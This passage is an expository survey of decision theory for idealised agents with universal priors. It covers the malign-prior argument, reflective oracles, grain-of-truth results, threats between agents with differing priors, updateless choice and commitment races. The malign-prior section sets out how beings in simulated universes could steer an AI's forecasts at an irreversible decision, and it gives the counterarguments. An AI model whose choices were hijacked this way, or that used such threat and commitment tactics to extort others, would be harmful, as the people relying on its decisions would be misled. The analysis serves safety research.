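Others think the probabilities are acceptable and the mistake is to multiply them by such large payoffs. The simplest alternative is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero when making a choice. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* tests this with someone who ignores probabilities of 1/20 or less. This person will agree to roll a twenty-sided die, winning a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and losing everything they own on a 20. Lowering the threshold doesn't fix this, because the same problem arises with a die that has more sides.

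The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million may pass the threshold, but if the agent splits it into a thousand versions with a probability of one in a billion each, none of them may pass. This is a serious problem for an agent with a universal prior, because every detailed account of a complicated world has a tiny probability.

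The probabilities are not obviously wrong, but successful prediction gives little reason to trust them at this scale. One observer could give the mugger's promise a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and another 10⁻⁴⁰, and their forecasts would have been equally good on any record anyone could collect. If the promise is worth 10³⁰, the first observer expects 10¹⁰ from paying and the second expects 10⁻¹⁰. The regret bound does not determine which of them should pay, so an agent who maximises an unbounded expected utility needs another reason to trust very small probabilities.

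### Agents inside hypotheses

A hypothesis can also affect a choice with ordinary stakes if it describes agents who want to influence that choice. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that universal priors give substantial weight to such hypotheses. Mark Xu set out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), where "malign" describes a prior whose forecasts such agents can steer.

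Xu's example is someone who uses a universal prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and reads off the typing. A third simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The universal prior counts only the length of each program, so a program can simulate a universe for trillions of years without losing any weight. The argument has five premises:

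1. Some very short programs describe universes in which life evolves.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings with goals come to control much of what happens.
3. They can work out which parts of their universe a short program might read as its output, and they can control some of those parts.
4. Some of them want to influence other universes. They look for people there who use a universal prior to make important decisions, reproduce what those people have observed, and then change the output at the moment of decision.
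5. The programs that read this output have at least a comparable total weight to the programs that describe the decision-maker's observations directly.

If all five premises are true, these beings control a large part of the forecast when the decision is made.

Xu supports the first premise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. In a suitable programming language, the rule takes about 6 bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes another 8 bytes, and an instruction for reading one cell at intervals takes 2. Allowing for error, Xu puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes, compared with at least a million bytes in the observations of someone making an important decision.

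The fifth premise is the hardest to judge. A direct program has to pick out a particular sensor on a particular planet, which may take many bits. The inhabitants of the other universe can save some of those bits by considering only important decisions made with a version of the prior that favours their own universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one in a thousand decisions is important. On these guesses, ignoring other cases saves them 30 to 40 bits.

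If a rival program and the direct program differ in length by ten bits, the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one right up to the decision. Nobody knows how to estimate such lengths to within ten bits.

The first two premises don't depend on anyone acting on the forecast. The third is about what the inhabitants can do, but the effort would seldom be worthwhile unless the forecast affected something they cared about. The fourth premise and the saving of bits behind the fifth both depend directly on someone using the forecast for an important decision. Xu adds that some beings might enjoy predicting unimportant things, but is unsure whether their influence would do any harm.

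The harm from a false prediction also depends on the decision it informs. If a rival hypothesis with 1,024 times the weight of the true one makes a false prediction, the observer loses about 10 bits and then recovers. A forecaster can accept that loss, but someone who has made an irreversible choice based on that one forecast cannot recover.

### Whether the inhabitants could control the output

Michael Cohen, the lead author of the work on curiosity and traps, replied to Christiano that the third premise fails. A universal machine simulates a universe on its working tape and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape can affect the simulated universe, so its inhabitants have no evidence about which events the machine reads, or whether a given event makes it print a 0 or a 1.

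In Cohen's view, they could infer only that if someone is still running their universe to make predictions, its output must have matched the data so far. It matched without their trying, so the best way to keep it matching would be to carry on as before. A deliberate change would be a guess that might end the simulation.

Christiano answered that they would only need to do better than chance. They could put the same message in many places at once, using star-sized patterns of matter, particle collisions of unprecedented energy or a quadrillion cameras. The direct program also needs a rule for producing output, and a rule that reads one ordinary camera on Earth is very complicated. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all output rules read that camera and 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the most energetic events in a universe. A message in those events would then have an advantage of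 400 bits. If only 1 per cent of civilisations made the attempt, that would reduce the advantage by only about 7 bits.

Christiano is right that both hypotheses must include an output rule, which adds to their length. Cohen's objection still has force because the inhabitants must make a huge effort without ever learning whether it works. The argument holds only if civilisations with goals sometimes choose to do this. A program that has to specify the motive loses much of its advantage in length.

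Xu considers two other objections based on program length. One is that the simplest output rules start reading at the beginning of time, before any life exists. But a direct program for what someone types today also has to specify a late starting time. The other is that a program that predicts correctly and then stops doing so must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program doesn't have to contain the switch, because the inhabitants decide when to make it.

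In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) questions whether the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to control it. They live in a computable universe, so they cannot calculate the prior they are trying to influence. The argument therefore works only if understanding a prior well enough to manipulate it takes much less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem often need very different amounts of computing power.

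Cole Wyeth originally thought there was no attack at all, because if a universal prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, perhaps we should too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth instead sees a weakness in the prior itself. We know that anyone who makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but a universal prior treats the observations as a stream that could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star. A hypothesis about beings who simulate only decision-makers therefore gets credit for explaining why the observations come from a decision-maker, which should not have been surprising.

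Wyeth still thinks universal priors are probably not malign in practice. For the priors to be malign, the other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of spare computing power, and its inhabitants must care about universes they will never see. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against the hypothesis. One commenter suggested that the fault might lie in the decision rule instead, because simulators have no reason to threaten an agent who would never give in. Another objected that an agent needs its prior to work out what situation it is in, so it can't simply disregard what the prior implies.

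### Penalties on computing time

The argument depends on programs that run for a very long time, so one remedy is to give slow programs less weight. A *speed prior* in effect adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps to produce its output counts as 100 bits longer. This penalty could be severe, because intelligent life would have to evolve, discover the laws of its universe and simulate other universes before it could influence anyone.

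A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that a limit on running time would usually exclude the true hypothesis as well, because simulating our universe would take too much computation. The remaining hypotheses would be fast approximations, some of which might themselves contain reasoning. Another commenter replied that a mixture with such a limit still has a regret bound relative to efficient predictors. But this bound, like the original one, does not rule out a single bad forecast at a crucial moment.

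A fast program might also account for the other universe without simulating it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers the hypothesis that Earth is a kind of zoo inside a larger world. A program could reason abstractly about how likely this is, and such reasoning can be short and quick. In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy likewise argued that the problem does not depend on the details of universal priors and that it threatens any agent that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough about which universes are likely to contain simulators.

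Xu discusses another remedy, in which the decision-maker could let very precise details of history determine the otherwise arbitrary choice of universal machine. The inhabitants of another universe would then have to simulate that history to learn which version of the prior to influence. If they could not, they would lose most of the 30 to 40 bits they had saved by choosing their targets. But inhabitants with enough computing power might find the history easy to simulate, and those without it might still succeed if many universes could coordinate their efforts.

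## Predicting agents who are predicting you

The agents in the argument about malign priors affect a decision only as hypotheses. Agents that a decision-maker meets are harder to predict than the weather, because what they do may depend on what they expect the decision-maker to do. When two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, whether each one stops depends on what they expect the other to do. If each driver tried to predict the other by simulating them in full detail, the first driver's simulation would have to include the second driver's simulation of the first, which would include another simulation of the second, and so on, so neither would ever finish.

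### Opponents outside the prior

AIXI's universal prior contains only semicomputable hypotheses. These cover every opponent that a program can imitate, but AIXI itself is not semicomputable, so the prior leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that the theorem on accurate prediction does not apply in such a world, and that two AIXI agents that meet may never learn to predict each other.

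The regret bound relative to computable predictors still holds, but the best computable predictor of an uncomputable opponent may be a poor one.

Weaker agents have the same problem. An agent that considers every possible opponent that computes for at most one second per move will usually need more than a second itself. If two such agents meet, neither is among the opponents the other considers. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

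### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied what happens if agents can avoid this, using players who repeat the same game for ever, know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. Each player has a prior over the others' policies and chooses the best response to it. A player's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the policies the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if every player's prior does, the players learn to predict each other, and their play comes as close as you like to an approximate Nash equilibrium. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own, and in an approximate one nobody can gain more than some small amount.

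The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that includes the best responses to priors over that class. Leike and colleagues illustrate it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets 0. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

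For each step t, the class contains a policy that cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. It also contains the policy that never defects first. Suppose a player thinks the opponent will either defect from step 10 onwards, with probability w, or never defect first. Counting from step 9, cooperating until the opponent defects is worth 30 − 18.9w, and defecting at once is worth 14. The player should therefore defect at step 9 if w is above about 0.85 and otherwise keep cooperating.

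Both of these responses belong to the class, and so does the response to any other prior over it. After a defection, the opponent will defect forever, so the only reasonable reply is to do the same. Until then, a player only has to decide when, if ever, to stop cooperating. Each player's prior therefore contains a grain of truth, and the two end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some point on.

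This no longer holds if we add *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player gives probability 0.9 to an opponent who will defect from step 10 onward and 0.1 to tit-for-tat. The best policy already in the class is to defect from step 9 onward, which is still worth 14. But the player can do better by defecting at step 9 and then cooperating at step 10. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, this restores cooperation, and if not, the player loses one point. This plan is worth about 14.7, but it is not in the enlarged class.

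Adding the new plan to the class may not be enough. Once the opponent takes that plan into account, the opponent's best response may change to something outside the class, and adding that can change the first player's best response again. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best responses to every prior over it that the players might hold. Until the 2010s, only toy examples of such classes were known, and several theorems suggested that large ones could not exist.

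### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large class by giving every agent access to a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, will print a 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle must say yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. If the program might never print anything, the oracle can assign the probability that it prints nothing to either 0 or 1.

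The oracle's random answers avoid a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will print a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong, because the program would always do the opposite. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the value at which the oracle may answer randomly. The program cannot contradict the oracle as Putnam's sequence contradicts a computable predictor, because the oracle's answer at that value carries no information.

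An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose the actions have values of 0.7 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that prints a 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks whether that probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which is harmless because the actions are equally good.

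Leike and colleagues prove that the policies a program can carry out with the oracle's help include every computable policy. The corresponding class of environments contains mixtures that dominate the whole class, and the policies optimal under those mixtures can also be carried out with the oracle's help. An agent can therefore have a prior that covers other agents as powerful as itself.

They also prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. The proof uses a procedure that lists all possible questions and searches for consistent answers to the first, then the first two, and so on, each time to greater precision. If a set of answers can't be extended, the procedure backtracks. Every answer eventually settles, but, as with a universal prior's forecasts, nobody can tell when.

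### What the players need to share

The 2016 paper did not fully prove that its class solves Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing proof. It constructs a single policy that dominates every policy in the class, and each player uses this policy as a model of every opponent. In any computable repeated game, the players' behavior then almost certainly eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

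The game of matching pennies shows why this is surprising. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. But a player who maximises expected value never needs to randomise, and has no reason to unless the two actions have exactly the same value.

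Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact in 2001 to argue that rational players generally cannot learn to predict each other. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, exact ties have probability zero, so the players stop randomising. The opponent then either cannot predict a player's moves, which means learning has failed, or can predict them and should exploit them. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class does not allow payoffs to be adjusted by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can produce exact ties through how it assigns missing probability.

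John Nachbar had shown that, in many repeated games, no class of policies can have four properties at once:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every policy that randomises, the class has a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

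The new class lacks the third property. It contains a policy that, at each step t, queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one takes an action at some step that the opposing policy never would.

These replies are sound, but they depend on all the players consulting the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can answer some questions differently. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known solution to the players' mutual reasoning, and they concede that the assumption of a shared oracle is critical and hard to justify. They speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. For two strangers, assuming a shared oracle means assuming much of the coordination that one might have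 hoped to explain.

When the players do not know what game they are playing, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But with dogmatic priors, both expect disaster if they change their policies, so they continue forever, even though they predict each other almost perfectly.

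Thompson sampling solves this, because players who use it keep exploring. Leike and colleagues prove that, in any computable game, the probability that each such player plays a nearly best response approaches one. This applies only to situations that arise in play, so the players may still be badly wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that models others who are modelling it has some reason to include itself in its model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents whose hypotheses are whole *universes*. Each universe assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as its observations, and the agent updates on both.

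The difference matters if another agent might be a copy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so an agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will defect. An agent that knows it faces an exact copy can reason that both will make the same choice, so cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. With these payoffs, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence should cooperate whenever it is more than half sure that the other is a copy.

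This is *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what one should expect after learning one had taken it. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action brings about, and recommends defecting even against a copy, because cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. The paper adopts the evidential theory partly because it permits cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate probabilities of this kind. Neither reason will persuade someone who thinks the causal theory is correct.

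By the main theorem, agents in a repeated game approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if each agent's mixture of universes contains a grain of truth and gives every possible history a positive probability. In this equilibrium, each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, and its beliefs about what will happen are nearly accurate.

One of the paper's examples shows how much the prior still matters. Two identical agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma but care only about the current round. Each starts with probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise thinks that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution would defect in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has a likelihood of m, because it needs only one such policy. The independent hypothesis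 needs two, so its likelihood is m². Each agent starts to cooperate once the copy hypothesis becomes the more probable one, which happens when

α > m/(1 + m)

Suppose m falls towards 0.2 as the run gets longer. An agent with α = 0.3 defects until m falls below about 0.43 and cooperates from then on. An agent with α = 0.1 always defects, because m/(1 + m) never falls below about 0.17. In both cases the agents end up predicting each other correctly.

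The paper suggests that a preference for short programs favours a large α, since describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones. That is true of any particular pair of complicated agents, but α is the total weight on all possible copies, and this total seems to depend on how many bits a machine needs for the instruction "use the same program again". If the instruction takes two bits, α might be about 1/4, and if it takes three, about 1/8. In the example, that difference would determine whether the agents settle into lasting cooperation or lasting defection.

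The paper gives two ways to provide the grain of truth, both of which require the agents to share an oracle. The first uses a reflective oracle, which lets agents with different priors interact and plan indefinitely far ahead, but assigns missing probability arbitrarily. The second, which is new, uses an oracle that answers questions about the forecasts of one particular universal mixture over universes that can consult that same oracle. The paper proves that such an oracle exists for every semicomputable universal prior. The second approach leaves missing probability unassigned, but each oracle works for only one prior, and agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

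### Many equilibria

Even agents who predict each other perfectly may not know what to do, because a game can have many equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, lasting cooperation and lasting defection are both stable, and the players' priors determine which one they reach. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees that play approaches some equilibrium, but doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium will be good for the players.

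The *equilibrium selection problem* is how separate agents can settle on the same equilibrium. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and each time both must choose whether to insist or yield:

| | Second insists | Second yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First insists** | −10 and −10 | 5 and −1 |
| **First yields** | −1.5 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff. By always yielding, the first agent can guarantee itself at least −1.5 a round, and the second at least −1. According to results known as *folk theorems*, if the agents are patient enough, almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than its guaranteed amount can be an equilibrium. Each agent keeps to the pattern because the other would punish a departure by insisting for many rounds.

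Taking turns is one such pattern, and it gives averages of 1.75 and 0.5. The second agent might find this unfair and propose that it insist in twelve of every nineteen rounds, which gives both about 0.9. Both proposals are reasonable, and each is part of an equilibrium. But if the first agent insists in half the rounds and the second in twelve of every nineteen, they will both insist in the same round at least 13 per cent of the time. Each agent may also treat the other's behaviour as a violation and start to punish it.

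A long enough series of rounds might solve this problem, because agents with a grain of truth would eventually learn to predict each other. But the theorem doesn't limit how much they lose before then, and some encounters happen only once.

### When priors differ about a threat

Agents can also fail to coordinate because they start with different priors. The standard theory of games with private information avoids this by assuming that all players have the same prior over what the others might know or want. But separate agents have no particular reason to share a prior, which is called the *prior selection problem*.

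Suppose one agent threatens another. The target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threatener carried out the threat, which would be the worst outcome for both. Only the threatener knows whether it has really committed itself. If the target gives probability q to a real commitment, refusing has an expected loss of 100q, so the target should give in only if q is above 0.2.

A threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the target to give in, so it needs to estimate the target's q.

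| Threatener's estimate of q | Target's actual q | What happens | Cost to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No threat | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The target gives in | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | No threat | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat | 100 |

In the last case, both agents choose sensibly given their beliefs, and both get the outcome they least wanted. This could not have happened if they had shared either value of q and known that they shared it.

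The example doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. Two agents with universal priors could disagree in this way because they use different universal machines, though this is an inference, not a published theorem. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, and 0.1 to odds of 1 to 9, which differ by a factor of about 3.9. To produce this gap, the difference in length between the programs for "committed" and "bluffing" need only change by about two bits from one machine to the other. If the threatener assumes that the target uses the same machine as itself, it will misjudge the target's q and make the threat.

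Past evidence may not settle the disagreement, because both programs could fit everything the agents have seen. Both agents may therefore have excellent forecasting records.

### Agreeing on a prior in advance

As one remedy, the people who build or instruct the agents could agree on a prior before the agents meet. They could even agree on the agents' complete policies, which would also settle the choice of equilibrium. If such detailed agreement is too difficult, they could agree only on how the agents should form probabilities in the most dangerous encounters.

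If the agents stated their probabilities and took the average, the target could defeat a threat by lying. Suppose both believe that a commitment has probability 0.3. If the target claims to believe 0, the average is 0.15, and the threat no longer works. A better method is to agree on a rule that scores probabilities by how well they fit the evidence both agents can see, and to use whichever probability scores best. But with two universal priors, both probabilities may fit the evidence equally well. The agents would then have to agree on the universal machine too, and a remaining difference of two bits would be too large.

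They might find this hard, because the choice affects who gains. Any shared value of q below 0.2 protects the target from the threat, and any value above it lets the threatener collect 20. A common prior keeps threats from being carried out, but extortion can still succeed. It also doesn't settle whether the target could do better by committing never to give in, which could start a race to commit first.

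### Unknown partners

Priors and equilibria may be the wrong terms for describing these failures. An agent's best action depends on whom it is dealing with, and a difference in priors is only one of many things it may not know about a partner. In the threat example, the threatener would make no threat if it knew that the target's q was 0.1. Two builders who can coordinate closely enough to give their agents identical priors could perhaps build a single agent instead. Solutions that rely on ideal reasoning may also fail because real agents do not reason ideally.

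The objection is right that the target and the threatener need information about each other more than identical beliefs. But builders may be able to agree on a few rules even if they can't agree on everything, and they may want several agents so that no single failure or owner determines the outcome. A method that fails even for ideal reasoners is unlikely to be reliable for ordinary ones.

A more technical objection is that two agents cannot both have complete Bayesian beliefs about each other. If A has beliefs about B, and B has beliefs about A, then A indirectly has beliefs about itself, which is usually impossible. Reflective oracles make it possible in principle, but both agents must share the oracle. Game theorists usually avoid the regress by giving both agents beliefs over the same set of worlds, where each world specifies what both agents believe. The agents can then assign different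 probabilities to the worlds without contradiction, but they must still agree on the set of worlds.

Both descriptions raise the same difficulty for someone deciding whether to act on a universal prior. The prior assigns probabilities to different kinds of partner, but in a first encounter those probabilities may depend mostly on the choice of machine, and the partner may have chosen a different one.

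## Choosing from the prior without updating

A target that had committed never to give in would receive few threats from anyone who knew about the commitment. But once a threat arrives, the target may lose less by giving in than by refusing, so a target that weighs its options only then will give in. When agents predict each other, the best policy to have beforehand often calls for an action that looks bad when the time comes. *Updateless choice* is a proposed solution in which the agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior and keeps to it whatever it observes. The agent needs no separate commitments, but its prior permanently influences what it does.

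### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid had it landed heads. The coin has landed heads, and you will never see Omega again. Nesov's version has a $10,000 prize and swaps heads and tails.

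Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent chooses by these values and pays, even without a contract. An agent that updates on seeing heads gives the tails world a weight of zero and refuses, although before the toss it would have signed a contract forcing it to pay.

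Refusing to pay is consistent. In the standard philosophical theory of choice over time, a *sophisticated* chooser predicts its own later choices and makes only plans it will carry out. It knows that it will refuse, so it never counts on the $1,000. But before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays if it could, and defenders of updateless choice see this as a sign that its rule is defective.

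*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a paper on when agents want to change their own decision rules, proves that an agent that picks its whole policy from its prior never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the world responds only to what the agent does and not to how it thinks. Under that assumption, every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same outward behaviour without it. But the agent uses its own prior to judge its rule, so the theorem would hold even if that prior were poor.

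### How evidence affects an updateless agent

An updateless agent still responds to what it observes, because a policy can specify different actions for different observations, such as taking an umbrella only if the sky is dark. In most situations it acts exactly as an updating agent would. Suppose that what an agent does after an observation o affects only what happens in cases where o occurs. To find the best policy, the agent can then consider each observation separately and choose the action a with the highest value of

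w₁ν₁(o)u₁(a) + w₂ν₂(o)u₂(a) + w₃ν₃(o)u₃(a) + …

Here wᵢ is the prior weight of world i, νᵢ(o) is the probability of o in that world, and uᵢ(a) is the value of taking action a in that world after o. By Bayes' theorem, the weights wᵢνᵢ(o) are the updated probabilities multiplied by a common factor, so an updating agent chooses the same action. A world in which o cannot happen adds nothing to the sum.

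In counterfactual mugging, what you would do after heads determines what you receive after tails. The tails world therefore keeps its full prior weight, even after you see heads.

This is why the prior continues to matter however much evidence arrives. In forecasting, two people with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. But suppose one person's prior gives tails a probability of 1/2 and another's gives it 1/20. For the second person, the expected value of paying is 0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $100 = −$45. Both see the coin land heads, but the first pays and the second refuses, and no further evidence about the coin will resolve their disagreement over whether to pay.

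Demski and colleagues use a variant to show when evidence should count. The coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first lets you watch some demonstration tosses. If there are ten and all land heads, Laplace's rule gives the official toss an 11/12 chance of heads, so the bet has an expected loss of about $8. If Omega considers only what you would do after those ten heads, you should refuse.

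Omega might instead set the chance of giving you the prize equal to the probability that you would have paid, averaged over every way the demonstration could have gone. You should then pay regardless of what you saw, because the coin is fair on average over all its possible biases. The right amount of updating therefore depends on how much Omega updates when it predicts you.

### Lizard World

A prior that includes Omega can also include beings who reward the opposite policy. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined No-mega, who gives money to people who would have refused Omega. Another calculated that if No-mega also gives $1,000, paying is worthwhile only if the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent.

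Demski's version, Lizard World, is ruled by lizards who value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy matches what an updating agent would do. Demski supposes that an agent starts out thinking it equally likely to find itself on Earth or in Lizard World. It then finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an updateless agent refuses even though it knows it is on Earth, because a policy of paying there would forfeit the reward in Lizard World.

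Lizard World can have this effect even if it is very unlikely. Suppose it has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and the agent meets Omega in all other cases.

| Reward in Lizard World | Expected gain from a policy of refusing | Expected gain from a policy of paying | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.95 | $450 | Pay |
| $100 million | $95 | $450 | Pay |
| $1 billion | $954 | $450 | Refuse |

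The choice reverses when the reward exceeds about $470 million ($450 × 2²⁰). Each extra bit in the program for Lizard World doubles the reward needed, so a 100-bit program would need nearly 6 × 10³² dollars. A reward that large could reverse the choice only if the agent's utility has a very high limit or none, as in Pascal's mugging. With a lower limit, many worlds that improbable might still reverse the choice together.

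A critic of Demski's argument pointed out that a broad prior also contains worlds that punish what the lizards reward, so the two kinds might cancel out. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Under a universal prior, the two kinds of world would cancel exactly only if their programs had the same total weight. If the opposite lizards offer the same reward but their world takes one more bit to describe, it cancels only half of the first world's influence, and a reward of about $940 million is still enough to reverse the choice. On another universal machine, the opposite lizards might have the shorter program.

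### Whether updating agents have the same problem

Another critic objected that the problem in Lizard World can also arise for agents that update. Such an agent might be convinced that a God who never intervenes in this life will reward people after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life, and no observation would change its mind. On this view, agents need a good prior whether or not they update, and a good prior gives such gods very little weight.

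Demski accepts that updating agents have a version of the problem, but thinks they have more ways to deal with it. Evidence can count for or against the apple-hating God. A preference for simplicity may give that God a low weight, or at least make its weight depend sensibly on the evidence. Someone can also correct the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. None of this helps much with Lizard World. An updateless agent uses the prior weight whatever the evidence, and correcting its estimates does not change that weight. The Lizard World hypothesis may also be fairly simple, since lizards who reward people in many worlds need not single out Earth.

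The dogmatic priors that trap AIXI weaken this defence of updating, because AIXI does update and still never tests the threat that holds it back. But Lizard World can influence an updateless agent even after evidence that would convince any updating agent that it is in a different world. A critic who relies on a good prior therefore needs more from that prior when the agent is updateless. Giving the true world some weight is enough to forecast well in the long run, but an updateless agent also needs suitable weights on worlds it will never visit.

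### Learning or keeping to the prior

According to Demski, agents need a broad prior to learn what world they are in, but an updateless agent with a broad prior may be swayed by so many imaginary worlds that it never acts on what it learns.

In one of Demski's examples, an agent does not know whether it should value puppies or rainbows. It gives each possibility a probability of one half and will receive conclusive evidence before it acts. It can produce 100 units of value by making rainbows if rainbows matter, or 90 by making puppies if puppies matter. If rainbows have value only when the rainbow hypothesis is true, and puppies only when the puppy hypothesis is true, the best policy is to follow the evidence.

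Some hypotheses are what Demski calls "nosy neighbours". They also count what the agent would have made if the other hypothesis had been true.

| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever the evidence shows to matter | 95 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, the agent makes rainbows even when it has proof that puppies are what matters. Someone who cares about what happens in other possible worlds might accept this. But the agent then cannot use evidence to correct its values, even though it started with equal confidence in both hypotheses.

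Repeating the mugging makes the drawback of ignoring evidence easier to see. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 every week because of the same coin toss, and would have paid you $1,000 every week if the coin had landed tails. After a hundred weeks, you have paid $10,000 to benefit a version of yourself that never existed. The hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first when judged from the prior, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many people who would pay once to have doubts by the hundredth week, and more if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, because the digit could never have been different.

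One way out, suggested by Demski, is to update eventually. The agent always acts from a prior, but gradually replaces it with one that takes account of older observations. It would pay Omega for a while and then stop. Demski offers this rule to show what updateless choice can get wrong, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it. An agent that knew its prior would change later would have a reason to prevent the change, because in the tails world the payments would also stop.

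A second response is to exclude from the prior any world that depends too heavily on what the agent would do elsewhere. But if such worlds are possible, excluding them is a mistake. A universal prior that excluded them would also no longer include every computable world.

Demski also sketches a compromise in which the possible versions of the agent bargain with each other. Suppose you start with $500 and Omega will ask five times. You maximise the product of what you have in the two cases instead of the average. Maximising the product is a standard way to model a bargain between two parties.

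| Times you agree to pay | Money if heads | Money if tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $1,500 | $950 | 600,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $2,500 | $1,400 | 750,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $3,500 | $1,850 | 700,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $5,500 | $2,750 | 0 |

Maximising the average means paying all five times, but maximising the product means paying twice. This fits the intuition that one should make some, but not unlimited, sacrifices for other possible versions of oneself. However, the heads version has no reason to join the bargain, because the tails version has nothing to offer it. Demski assumes that both have already agreed to a wider exchange.

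### Commitment races

Keeping to a prior is most attractive when other agents are watching. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes how a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. Both drivers therefore have a reason to commit early, before they have thought carefully, but if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. Becoming updateless amounts to making many such commitments at once.

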